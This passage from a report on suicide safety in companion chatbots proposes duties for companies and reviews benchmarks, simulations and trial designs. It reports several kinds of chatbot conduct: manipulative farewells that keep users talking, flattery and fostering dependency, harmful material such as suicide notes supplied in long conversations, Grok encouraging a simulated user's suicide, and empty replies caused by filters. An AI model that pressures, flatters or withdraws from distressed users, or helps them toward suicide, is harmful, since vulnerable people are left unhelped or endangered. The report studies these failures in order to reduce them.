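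A companion chatbot combines features of several of these cases. The user starts contact, as with the Bristol card, and software writes the messages, as in Sydney. The user can also make contact as often as the most persistent crisis-line callers do. No trial has tested this combination on people at risk, so the eight obligations that follow are inferences, some much firmer than others. They fall on the company that runs the chatbot, however it markets the product.

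### Ask directly about suicide

If a user shows signs of suicidal thoughts, the chatbot should ask about them in plain words. This obligation has the best safety evidence of any here. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* and other reviews found no significant harm from asking. Repeated questions seem safe too. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes a 2026 study that screened children repeatedly, including some with a history of suicidal thoughts.

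It is less clear that asking helps. In *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, suicidal ideation fell nearly twice as much in adolescents as in adults after the questions, but some of that fall would have happened anyway. *How to Ask About Suicide?* treats the best wording as an open question. People in these studies usually had another person to turn to if they reported suicidal thoughts, but a chatbot's user may not.

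Users may tire of a chatbot that treats every bleak joke as an emergency, and they can censor what they type to avoid being asked about suicide. The chatbot should therefore ask once, explain why, and return to what the person wanted to talk about if the answer is no. Professionals probably ask too little more often than too much. McCabe, Sterno and colleagues screened recordings of 319 outpatient visits in British mental health services and found exchanges about suicidal ideation in only 77 (*How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, 2017).

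### Why the response must be graded

What a chatbot should do beyond asking depends on how far anyone can trust the software that looks for signs. Suppose that 0.15% of users are at risk in a given week, which is OpenAI's estimate of the share who express explicit suicidal planning or intent. Suppose also that the software flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99% of everyone else (its specificity). These are the results for 100,000 users:

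| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Not at risk | 999 | 98,851 | 99,850 |
| Total | 1,134 | 98,866 | 100,000 |

Only 135 of the 1,134 flags are correct, or about 12%. The software wrongly flags just one in a hundred of the people who are not at risk, but they outnumber those who are by 666 to one. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025 (ABC7 Bay Area, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, 2025). At that scale, the software would flag about nine million people a week, eight million of them wrongly, and miss 120,000 who were at risk. If a person spent five minutes on each flag, the company would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers.

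The result depends heavily on specificity. If specificity were 99.9%, 57% of the flags would be correct. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. Some of the "false" flags would be worth following up, because a user can be in serious distress without expressing a plan.

A crisis detector's flags are more often correct where crises are more common. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock's *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* describes software on Koko, an app where people post about their troubles and other users reply. In tests, the software had a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 98%. If 0.15% of users were at risk, fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct. But crises were much more common on Koko, and 65.5% of people flagged there agreed they were in one.

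The researchers expected only about 10% of flags to be wrong, and suspected that some people who denied being in crisis were hiding one. They noted that these people later reported using crisis services about as often as the others. But the 10% figure comes from a test sample in which crises were apparently much more common than on the live app. With the same accuracy, roughly a quarter to a third of flags on the live app would be wrong, so most of the denials may have been true. A company shouldn't assume that a user who denies being in crisis is lying.

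Software that tries to predict suicide has the same problem. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies and found that between 6% and 17% of those flagged as high risk later harmed themselves or died by suicide. It concluded that such predictions are too inaccurate to decide who gets help, and that everyone treated for self-harm should have their needs assessed. Recognising what a user has just written is easier than predicting suicide, but Mad in America's *Meta-Analysis Finds Asking About Suicidal Thoughts Does Not Predict Suicide* describes a review of 70 studies in which reported suicidal thoughts were only weakly associated with later suicide. A chatbot should therefore ask about suicidal thoughts to learn what help the person needs, rather than to predict suicide.

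When most flags are wrong, the first response has to be one that does little harm to someone who is fine. More intrusive steps need stronger grounds:

| What the chatbot has to go on | What it should do | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A flagged message | Ask plainly about suicide | An unnecessary question |
| The user reports suicidal thoughts | Listen, help with a safety plan, show where to get help and offer check-ins | Some unwanted attention |
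| The user reports intent or a plan, or keeps returning to the subject | Offer to bring in a person now, and ask whom else to tell | Some loss of privacy |
| An attempt is in progress or seems imminent | Urge the user to get emergency help and pass the case at once to a trained person, who decides whether to send it | Possibly police at the door |

Suppose that when the chatbot asks, 70% of the 135 people at risk say yes, and so do 5% of the 999 others (both percentages are invented). About 144 people would then have said yes, two thirds of them at risk, and humans could realistically help a group that size. But about 40 people at risk would have said no. They should still see where to get help, and the chatbot should ask again if new signs appear.

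Crisis lines grade their responses in a similar way, as does the trial of texts to veterans and service members in *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention*. Participants who report elevated suicidal thoughts first see crisis numbers and a prompt to think of people they could contact. Worrying answers also alert the research staff, who review each case, consult a psychologist if necessary and follow up when appropriate. Grading could delay help for someone about to act, so a user who reports an attempt in progress should go straight to the last step.

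### Never supply methods or encouragement

A chatbot should not tell a suicidal user how to die or agree that they should, whether in the first message or after six months of nightly conversation. The evidence that describing methods does harm is observational but fairly strong, because suicides by the same method rise after media reports of how a celebrity died. The evidence that encouragement does harm is weaker. Both kinds of evidence come from mass media, and no ethical experiment could measure either effect in private conversations.

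This obligation is most likely to fail in long conversations, as Sophie Rottenberg's third request for a farewell note suggests. A separate check on every reply before the user sees it would be less likely to fail when a user persists. The check also needs access to what the user disclosed earlier, since a harmless question can become dangerous after a suicidal message. OpenAI has tested "safety summaries" meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges over time. Users in its internal tests had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, so this kind of protection need not make ordinary conversation worse.

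A chatbot can adapt its answer to what a user has at home or how frightened they are, which a website does not do, even if the same information is available there. Novelists and researchers may have good reasons to ask about suicide, but a novelist rarely needs working instructions. The chatbot can refuse to give those and still discuss grief, characters or research.

### Hand over to a human and check that it worked

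*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources, which is the step before a handover. A person in danger needs more than a referral, because about half of the crisis-line callers given a mental health referral did not use it.

The Koko trial is the most direct evidence that software can improve on showing a number. Jaroszewski and colleagues randomised 39,450 new users in 2017, and 1,580 of them later wrote posts that the app flagged. All 1,580 saw a list of crisis services. In the treatment group, the app also asked how likely they were to use one, and only 21.8% said "very likely". It asked the others what was stopping them and offered a short reply to each worry. These were the most common answers:

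| Reason for not using a crisis service | Share of reluctant users |
|---|---|
| Only wanted a conversation | 53.1% |
| Worried that someone would call the police | 42.5% |
| Felt that their thoughts were too intense | 30.7% |
| Distrusted professionals | 19.7% |
| Had no phone | 13.7% |

Several hours later, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the control group said they had used a crisis service (risk ratio 1.23, confidence interval 1.03 to 1.46). Only 41% of the 1,580 participants answered. If none of the others used a service, the figures are 20.5% and 16.1%. People at high risk were, if anything, less likely to answer, and the trial did not measure whether anyone was safer. One of the researchers co-founded Koko. Still, a few sentences about a person's reasons for not calling appear to lead more people to use a crisis service than a phone number alone, and they take almost no effort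 to add.

If a user agrees to contact someone, the chatbot should later ask whether they got through, using Koko's follow-up question as a model. Most Koko users did not answer that question, so if a user doesn't reply, the company should try again, ideally through a person.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that can alert someone the user has named. OpenAI promises human review of each case and aims to complete it in under an hour. Koko's moderators took 77 seconds on average, though they were judging short posts. An hour may be reasonable for asking a friend to check in, but it is far too slow for an attempt in progress.

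Forced handovers could backfire. China's draft rules would have required a person to take over a conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm. The scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger's sudden appearance in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). This is a good reason to ask first and introduce the person by name and role, but a much weaker reason to leave someone alone with software during an attempt.

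### Offer check-ins after a disclosure

After a user discloses suicidal thoughts, the company should offer to send a few short messages over the following months. The evidence that such messages, known as caring contacts, reduce suicide attempts is mixed, but they are cheap, and few people ask for them to stop.

Motto's rule about asking nothing of the patient matters even more for a company that profits when people return. A check-in meant to get the user to open the app would serve the company more than the user. The messages should come by text or email, make sense without a reply, contain no promotion, list ways to reach other people, and let the user stop them with a one-word reply. They should start within a day or so, because about a third of repeat attempts after self-harm happen in the first month.

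It isn't clear how well this carries over to a machine, since an automated message can't show that a person has kept reaching out. If users can reply, someone also has to be ready to respond when they report danger.

Check-ins might deepen a user's attachment to the chatbot or keep reminding them of a bad night. The Manchester pilot is a reason not to assume that friendly messages are always safe. A company should therefore ask for consent, set an end date and test the messages in a randomised trial before sending them to everyone.

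### Put no pressure on users to stay or return

A chatbot should let users leave without making them feel guilty or hinting at what they will miss. De Freitas's experiments, described in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), are good evidence that such messages keep people talking. Nobody has tested whether these messages harm suicidal users. The obligation applies even without that evidence, because the messages were more likely to keep people talking out of curiosity or anger than enjoyment.

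"Goodbye" can itself be a sign of danger, so a chatbot that always lets the user leave immediately could miss a suicidal user's last message. If there are other signs of danger, the chatbot should ask whether the user is safe before they leave. That question serves the user, and a company can distinguish it from pressure to stay by what the chatbot does next. Once the user has answered and is not in immediate danger, the chatbot should say goodbye and stop.

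### Treat heavy use as a signal

Crisis lines have learned that frequent callers are often lonely and sometimes in immediate danger. Studies of chatbots also link heavy use with loneliness, but none shows that either causes the other.

A change in someone's pattern of use is a better sign of risk than their total hours, particularly after a disclosure, because most heavy users of a general assistant are probably writing code or doing homework. If a user who has mentioned suicide begins talking to the chatbot through the night, the chatbot should ask how they are and whom else they have talked to. The company should not count those hours as evidence that the product is working.

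Some adults will object that how much they talk to a chatbot is their own business. This is a sound objection to a compulsory limit, and there is no good evidence that limits help. It is a weaker objection to a question the user can decline to answer.

### Give notice before changing or withdrawing a persona

The letters and postcards ended on a preset schedule, but a company can change a chatbot's personality overnight. Companies should warn users before changing or withdrawing a persona that people have grown attached to, let them keep their conversations and give them time to say goodbye. Companies should also offer check-ins or a human contact during the change to users who have disclosed suicidal thoughts.

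This obligation has the weakest evidence of the eight. Motto's trial provides only weak evidence that protection fades when contact does, and users of warm chatbots felt sadder at parting. No study has measured suicidal behaviour after a companion changed or disappeared. But giving notice takes little effort, and anyone who has encouraged a daily attachment has some responsibility for how it ends.

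If a persona is encouraging users to die, the company should remove it the same day and explain afterwards. Smaller safety changes can also come before any explanation, within a single conversation. After strong reactions from users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that ChatGPT might switch models mid-chat when a conversation became sensitive, and that it would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). A safer model is worth having, but a person who has just confided something painful may take a sudden change of tone as a rebuff. Explaining the switch in a sentence, without waiting for the user to ask, could prevent that.

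### Be truthful about the machine and its readers

A chatbot should say that it is a machine, that it is not a therapist even if the user asked it to act as one, and that staff or others may sometimes see the conversation. This obligation rests mainly on honesty, so it would hold even if a trial found that deception made people feel better.

Truthfulness may have drawbacks. People feel less heard when they learn that AI wrote a message, and someone who knows that staff may read the conversation could keep their worst thoughts to themselves. But a user who later discovers that staff were secretly reading may never confide in anyone again. The trial of texts to veterans and service members handles this well by telling people before they enrol that the researchers may contact clinicians or emergency services if a participant seems to be in danger of suicide. Participants also have to answer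 true-or-false questions about the study's procedures and safety measures. Companies could put the same facts in a few plain sentences before a user first confides something personal.

Reassurance has to be truthful too. Koko told users who feared the police that rescues happen in fewer than 1% of cases. That was roughly right for crisis-line calls overall, but when counsellors judged that a caller was at imminent risk, they sent emergency services without consent about a quarter of the time. The reassurance was least accurate for the people in most danger. It would be more truthful to tell users that rescues are rare but much more likely when someone seems about to act, and that counsellors try other steps first.

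### Privacy, autonomy and what users will stop saying

Privacy is a reason to keep humans out of most flagged conversations. With the accuracy assumed above, reviewing every flag would expose the conversations of more than seven people who are not at risk for each person who is. If the chatbot asks first, many of those people can clear up the mistake before a stranger reads their conversation.

Detecting suicide risk also creates records. A note that a user was suicidal last spring could help a chatbot respond safely, but it could harm the user if an employer or an abusive partner saw it. A company should keep only the information the safeguard needs and never use it for advertising. Users should be able to see and delete the note. Deletion might remove information that would have helped later, but that risk is worth accepting for most adults, because people who can't control such records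 have a strong reason not to disclose anything.

Nobody knows how many users would stop confiding if they expected a human to find out. The number could be large, since 42.5% of reluctant users in the Koko data did not want the police called. If half of the people at risk stopped disclosing, a detector that caught 90% of those who still disclosed would find only 45% of the total, so a more intrusive system could find fewer people in danger than a less intrusive one.

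Adults who can make their own decisions may refuse check-ins, referrals and contacts, and most of these obligations only require a company to offer them. Sending help against someone's wishes needs a far stronger justification, such as an attempt in progress. Some people reject even that exception, but many are ambivalent during an attempt, so doing nothing may also go against their wishes.

### Whether a chatbot is better than nobody

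Defenders of companion chatbots can point out that some users would otherwise talk to no one. Most people in crisis do not use 988, and more than half of Koko's reluctant users just wanted to chat. For someone with no one to call, a conversation that helps them get through the night could matter a great deal.

This may be true of some users, but nobody has shown that it is true of people at risk of suicide in general. Many people who confide in chatbots also have someone else to turn to. Most respondents to Varadarajan and colleagues' survey had other care, and NPR reported that Rottenberg had a therapist, her parents and a best friend. For someone in her position, a chatbot may take the place of a harder conversation with a person who could do more.

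Even where the argument holds, it supports keeping chatbots available and gives little reason not to make them safer. A lonely user loses nothing if a chatbot refuses to describe methods or stops sending guilt-inducing farewells. The cost of handing users over to a human is a more serious concern. If it led companies to ban anyone who mentioned suicide, the most isolated users could lose their only confidant. Lawmakers should make it harder for companies to meet their obligations by excluding the users those obligations protect, and companies could share the cost of trained staff.

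Users who have nobody to name as a Trusted Contact need a paid or volunteer helper in that role, perhaps from a crisis centre. The Veneto service did this for thousands of people who lived alone.

### How current law and practice compare

China's final rules on companion chatbots took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the duties, several of which protect adults more fully than American state laws do:

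| Obligation | American state laws | China's rules | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | Detection and referral; none is known to require a question | Calming messages that encourage the user to seek help | Chatbots detect distress well but often fail to refer |
| No methods or encouragement | California requires a protocol to prevent suicide content | Ban on content that encourages, glorifies or implies suicide | OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse, but long conversations have weakened its safeguards |
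| No pressure to stay | Mostly for minors | No obstructing a user who wants to leave | Several popular apps pressured users who said goodbye |
| Check-ins | None known | None | None known |
| Handover and check | Escalation in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon | The company must intervene and tell a guardian or emergency contact | Trusted Contact, with no described check that help arrived |
| Heavy use as a signal | Timed reminders in some states | Reminders every two hours; no designing for addiction | Break reminders in ChatGPT |
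| Notice of changes | None known | Notice before a service closes | Character.AI gave minors less than a month |
| Truthfulness | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI | The same, with limits on sharing conversations | ChatGPT warns users that it may alert a Trusted Contact |

State laws are strongest on truthfulness. Tobey and colleagues report that several of the companion chatbot laws, and at least eight others that deal only with mental health chatbots, restrict chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health professionals. These rules generally don't address who may read what users tell a chatbot.

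China's final rules no longer mention a person taking over the conversation, which answers Daum's objection, but they still require companies to contact someone when a user's life is in danger. Companies must collect the name of a guardian or emergency contact when a user signs up. This requirement could reach people who would never switch on an optional feature, but it could also alert a relative the user fears, and it offers no obvious solution for users who have nobody to name. Trusted Contact gives users more autonomy because they choose the contact, who must accept within a week, and can remove them at any time. However, it protects only people who plan ahead.

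China's fines are small for a large company. They can reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm, although regulators can also order a service to stop. In California, users injured by a violation can sue. Under both systems, the clearest duties concern what the chatbot writes and whether it refers the user to help or alerts someone else. A company could meet these duties without ever learning whether anyone reached the user.

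## How companion chatbots should be tested and monitored

In nearly all tests of how chatbots respond to suicidal users, researchers write or simulate messages from someone in crisis, send them to a chatbot and grade the replies. These tests can catch dangerous replies before a real person sees them, but they involve no suicidal users, so they can't show whether a chatbot makes anyone safer.

### Scripted messages

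The simplest test is to ask a chatbot a single question. PsyPost describes a 2025 study in which researchers sent 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots, 100 times each. All three refused every time to directly answer the questions that clinicians had rated as very high risk. That is reassuring, but someone in crisis seldom asks only one question.

Wojciech Pichowicz and two colleagues at a Polish medical school tested 24 mental health apps and five general models, including ChatGPT and Gemini. They sent the chatbots a series of messages that started with low mood and ended with immediate danger. The series was based on a standard suicide risk questionnaire, according to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*. They rated none of the 29 chatbots as adequate, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026).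 They rated 15 as marginal, meaning that the response was lacking but unlikely to increase the risk, and 14 as inadequate.

Of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave a number for another country. Most gave American numbers, so an American user would have fared better than these grades imply. For users elsewhere, the fault is serious. Even after the testers gave their location, just over half of the chatbots provided the right number.

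In October 2025, other researchers tested chatbots with simulated teenagers in crisis. General models failed to refer the teenagers to help in about a quarter of conversations, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*. Companion chatbots did worse on all five measures, including empathy. Yet the largest tests of 2026 cover general models, so companion chatbots have had the least scrutiny.

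### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models from ten companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. This is very probably the research that Nix reported in TIME. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations. For each conversation, a language model drafted a list of things a good reply should do, and a clinician revised the list and weighted each item by importance. Three language models then graded the chatbot's last reply against the list. Their majority verdicts matched the clinicians' judgements at least as well as those judgements matched one another.

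| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Point to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Give a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models were much better at avoiding harm than at giving help. The low score for disclaimers matters least, because the drafting model had put a disclaimer on every list whether or not the situation called for one.

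The study's best-known figure is that models missed at least one of the listed steps for getting help in 35.3% of the crises they had fully recognised. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) overstates this by describing it as a failure to direct users to a hotline. Rein and colleagues read 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that 77% named a crisis line or emergency service at some point, while 5.5%, equivalent to about 2% of all fully recognised crises, offered no route to human help. Recognition may be a larger problem, since the models met every criterion for it in only 68% of the conversations where the researchers could measure this. Some replies in the other 32% may have been adequate, because clinicians disagreed about whether a reply has to name the distress or can show recognition of it in other ways.

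Muse Spark 1.2 had the highest overall score, 88.4%, against 71.4% for the median model. It also wrote the longest replies, with a median of 747 words. Longer replies are more likely to meet the items on a checklist, and Muse Spark 1.2 fell to seventh when scores were adjusted for length. Someone in crisis may not read 747 words, so a company that trains its model to score well on such checklists could make the model less useful.

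Safeguards can also fail by leaving the user without a reply. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in up to 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a content filter. This happened in 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A test that counts refusals as safe would count these empty replies as safe too. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* describes a similar problem.

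### Simulated users and longer conversations

Fixed scripts can't react to what a chatbot writes, so some researchers use a second language model to play the user. Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published the largest such test in August 2026. The test ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more lifelike. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours that Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

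The recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. Many of the remaining failures came when a user presented a dangerous request as a practical task, such as writing a farewell note. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that a single reply may now urge the user to seek support and also supply harmful material. A company that counted only referrals to support would record that reply as a success.

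Mpathic, a Seattle company, tested six models in 300 clinician-designed role plays. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers but did worse when risk was subtle or emerged gradually. Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and found that they had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide. But their performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations, according to a passage from the report quoted in Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*.

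Tests differ in what they count as a long conversation. Nearly all multi-turn conversations in *DistressBench* contain three user messages. Transluce's average about 20 messages, counting both sides, and Mpathic's run for 10 to 15 turns. SIM-VAIL, an academic test of nine chatbots, stops after 10 turns, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

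More demanding tests tend to find more failures. Rein and colleagues had testers try to provoke one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, in 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each. Eighteen conversations contained at least one violation, most often flattery or excessive agreement, and ten involved emotional dependency. The testers were looking for failures, so these rates don't apply to ordinary users. IBTimes UK describes a test of five models over 116 turns with a simulated user who was losing touch with reality. xAI's Grok encouraged the user's suicide, while Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognised the warning signs. The test used the same simulated user for all five models, so the ranking might differ with another.

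### Whether newer models do better

Newer models are better than those of 2024 and early 2025 at avoiding the worst replies. In Transluce's simulations, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer API, without the consumer apps' safeguards, so the improvement for ordinary users may have been smaller.

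OpenAI's own comparison of a newer model with GPT-4o supports the same conclusion. The company reported roughly 95% reliability in long conversations. But if each difficult conversation had an independent 5% chance of going wrong, a user who had one every night for a month would have nearly an 80% chance of getting at least one bad answer.

A new version of a model isn't always an improvement. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 84.9% on *DistressBench*, below the 88.4% of version 1.2. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 72.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 74.9% on the conversations that both answered. These differences are small, but a company can't assume that an update has kept the safeguards of the model it replaces.

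### What simulations leave out

Someone who sends a companion chatbot 50 messages a night sends about 9,000 in six months. No test described here is nearly that long, and none reproduces the trust, habits and shared history that build up over that time. More realistic simulations will help. *SimAI* (2026) builds each simulated patient from a network of linked thoughts, emotions and behaviours, and 30 mental health professionals and trainees rated these patients as more authentic than those built by other methods. But a simulated patient can't go to hospital, phone a sister or die, so even a perfect simulation would measure only the conversation.

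Little is known about what happens outside the simulations. In August 2026 Alexander Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots and identified 22 kinds of harm. They concluded that it is unclear how often problems such as flattery occur and how they affect users, according to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026). Voss reports that Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line has pointed out that nobody knows who follows up a chatbot's referral. Rein and colleagues warn against reading their scores as a measure of care delivered.

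### Testing before release

Companies should still run scripted and simulated tests, because a chatbot that fails them isn't ready for real users. The tests should cover the situations that seem most dangerous for isolated users: a third request after two refusals, a disclosure made weeks earlier, a goodbye, and the withdrawal of a persona. Some tests should run over many simulated days with the chatbot's memory on.

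Companies should test the app people use, since the underlying model may behave differently. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared apps with APIs in conversations about delusions and found that they behaved differently. Transluce found that, apart from banners showing where to get help, the apps were not generally safer. Companies should also repeat the tests before every update and run each scenario many times, because replies vary.

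The more test conversations a company runs, the rarer the failures it can rule out. If 300 conversations produce no dangerous reply, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. NPR estimates that about 1.35 million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 1% of them is 13,500 people. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure. Transluce has shown that tests of this size are feasible.

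### Reviewing real conversations

Crisis lines did not learn how often helpers failed to ask about suicide until researchers listened silently to real calls. Chatbot companies similarly need outside clinicians to regularly read a sample of real conversations, with names and other identifying details removed.

Reviewers who read only the conversations that the software flags will never find the ones it missed, and a simple random sample of the rest won't find many either. With the detection rates assumed earlier in this report, 15 of the 98,866 people the software doesn't flag are at risk, so reviewers would have to check about 6,600 people to find one. They should concentrate on conversations that the software nearly flagged, on users who have disclosed suicidal thoughts before, and on users whose use has risen sharply. A smaller random sample would show whether this selection misses a whole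 type of case.

Experts may disagree when they rate a chatbot's replies, which Stanford University (2026) describes as a problem for companies that use such ratings to make models safer. Rein and colleagues measured clinicians' agreement using kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa was 0.64 when clinicians judged whether a reply met a specific criterion, but only about 0.05 for overall judgements, such as whether they would send the reply themselves. Reviewers should therefore answer narrow questions, such as whether the chatbot asked about suicide or gave a working phone number. Companies should also report how often reviewers disagreed, because an average could hide a real dispute about what good care is.

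Privacy is the strongest objection to human review. Users should be able to refuse it without losing the service, although the sample will then be less representative. The patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce don't expose anyone's words and help make simulations realistic, but they can't show how a chatbot answered a particular person.

### Randomised trials of single features

Reviewers can identify poor replies, but finding out whether a feature changes what happens to users requires comparing people who have it with people who don't. Companies can test one feature at a time by randomising existing users, without withholding the companion from anyone. For example, they could test check-ins after a disclosure, or compare a farewell that suggests contacting a friend with a plain one. They can also test both features in the same people by randomising each separately, which takes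 no more participants than testing one, as long as neither feature alters the effect of the other.

The number of people needed depends on how common the outcome is and how much the feature changes it. Trials typically aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If p₁ is the share of people with the outcome in one group and p₂ the share in the other, the number needed in each group is approximately:

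n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a fall in suicide attempts from 15% to 9%, roughly the result of the trial of texts to American soldiers and Marines, the sum in brackets is 0.1275 + 0.0819 = 0.2094. Dividing by 0.06², or 0.0036, gives 58.2, and multiplying by 7.84 gives 456.

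| Outcome | Change to detect | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts, as in the military trial | 15% to 9% | About 460 |
| Suicides over two years, as in Motto's trial | 3.6% to 1.7% | About 1,120 |
| Attempts in a year after contacting the veterans' crisis line | 7.6% to 5.7% (a quarter fewer) | About 2,700 |
| The same | 7.6% to 6.84% (a tenth fewer) | About 18,200 |
| Suicides in a year, general American population | A quarter fewer | About 1.5 million |

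The first two rows are optimistic because they assume effects as large as those that small trials happened to find. The evidence on postcards and texts better fits a reduction of 10% to 15%, if there is any, so the fourth row is the safer guide. Motto's figures also come from people who had just left hospital and refused care, and most chatbot users are at far lower risk.

These figures include only people whose outcomes the researchers know. If researchers lose touch with 30% of participants, as happened in the military trial's follow-up on suicide attempts, they need to enrol about 650 people in each group instead of 460. That trial had data on 461 people in total, so even if texts lowered the share of people who attempted suicide from 15% to 9%, it had only about an even chance of detecting the difference.

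Refusals increase the number of people a trial needs even more. Suppose that only half of the people offered check-ins accept, and that the offer does nothing for the rest. The share of the whole group who attempt suicide would then fall from 15% to 12%, and the trial would need about 2,030 people in each group. Leaving out those who refused would make the trial smaller, but the groups would no longer be comparable.

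A trial in Idaho has a good design. According to a summary by the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, it will enrol 894 adults and teenagers at risk of suicide, all of whom will get usual care. One third will also get 25 caring texts over a year, without being able to reply. Another third will get 25 texts they can reply to, and a person will write back. The trial could therefore show whether being able to reply matters, which is the most important open question in research on caring contacts. With 298 people in each group, it would have only about a 60% chance of detecting a fall in attempts from 15% to 9%, but its main outcome combines suicidal thoughts and behaviour, which are more common than attempts alone. The foundation also projects that caring contacts could reduce American suicide deaths by 10% to 20%, but the trials so far are too weak to support that figure, which is a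 good reason to run this one.

### Why large platforms could run these trials

Most suicide prevention trials are too small because recruiting is slow and expensive, a problem large platforms don't have. If one in a hundred of the 1.35 million people in NPR's estimate agreed to take part, a week of invitations to ChatGPT users would bring in about 13,500 participants, and three weeks would be enough for a trial that could detect a reduction of one tenth. Sending the invitations would cost little, but following participants up and paying staff to respond to those in danger would be expensive.

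A companion app with a million weekly users would recruit only about 15 trial participants a week if suicidal users were as common there and as willing to take part. Smaller companies could run a joint trial, overseen by a university or public health agency, that uses the same messages and measures the same outcomes in every app.

### What to measure, and in whom

Time spent in the app shouldn't count as a benefit, because people can become more attached to a chatbot without becoming healthier. The main outcome should be the share of people who attempt suicide. Trials should also report the total number of attempts, but a few people with many attempts could skew that figure. A trial should also record deaths from any cause, whether people received care (not just whether the chatbot mentioned it), and how much time they spend with other people.

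Researchers should follow everyone who enrolled, including those who delete the app. They should also ask the chatbot group and the comparison group the same questions equally often, which staff in the World Health Organization's trial did not do. But surveys are also a form of contact, so if researchers ask the comparison group about suicide every week and help those who say yes, that group gets something close to the Veneto service. The trial may then find no difference because both groups have improved. A few surveys, combined with hospital and death records where participants agree, would affect the comparison less.

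Researchers should plan to report results separately for people who have harmed themselves before and for isolated users. The Bristol trial was too small to show whether its card worked differently for people with earlier self-harm. If half of a trial's participants were isolated, detecting a difference between isolated and other users as large as the feature's average effect would take about four times as many participants as detecting the average effect itself, or around 1,800 in each group instead of 460. Researchers who can't recruit that many should still publish the results for each subgroup with confidence intervals so that others can pool them.

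### When to stop a trial

An independent committee should review the results during the trial and be able to end it. The rules for stopping have to be set before the first review, because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If a feature has no effect, a committee that tests for a difference five times at the usual 5% level will still find a "significant" one about 14% of the time.

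Stopping a trial early should require stronger evidence for benefit than for harm. The Christchurch researchers stopped recruiting early because of an apparent benefit that disappeared on closer analysis. Such a mistake can leave a useless feature in place for years. If researchers stop a trial because of apparent harm, they might lose a useful feature, but they spare participants the risk and can test a revised version later.

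A committee sees only totals, so it can't protect individuals in the meantime. Staff need to read worrying survey answers quickly and contact the people who gave them, whichever group they are in.

### Consent and comparison groups

Withholding check-ins from some users during a trial isn't clearly unfair, because nobody knows whether check-ins would save lives, and the Manchester pilot is a reminder that friendly contact might do harm. A company that gives everyone an untested feature is also experimenting, but has no comparison group to show the feature's effect. If it can't introduce the feature for everyone at once, it can choose at random who gets it first, as researchers did when 17 crisis centres were waiting for training.

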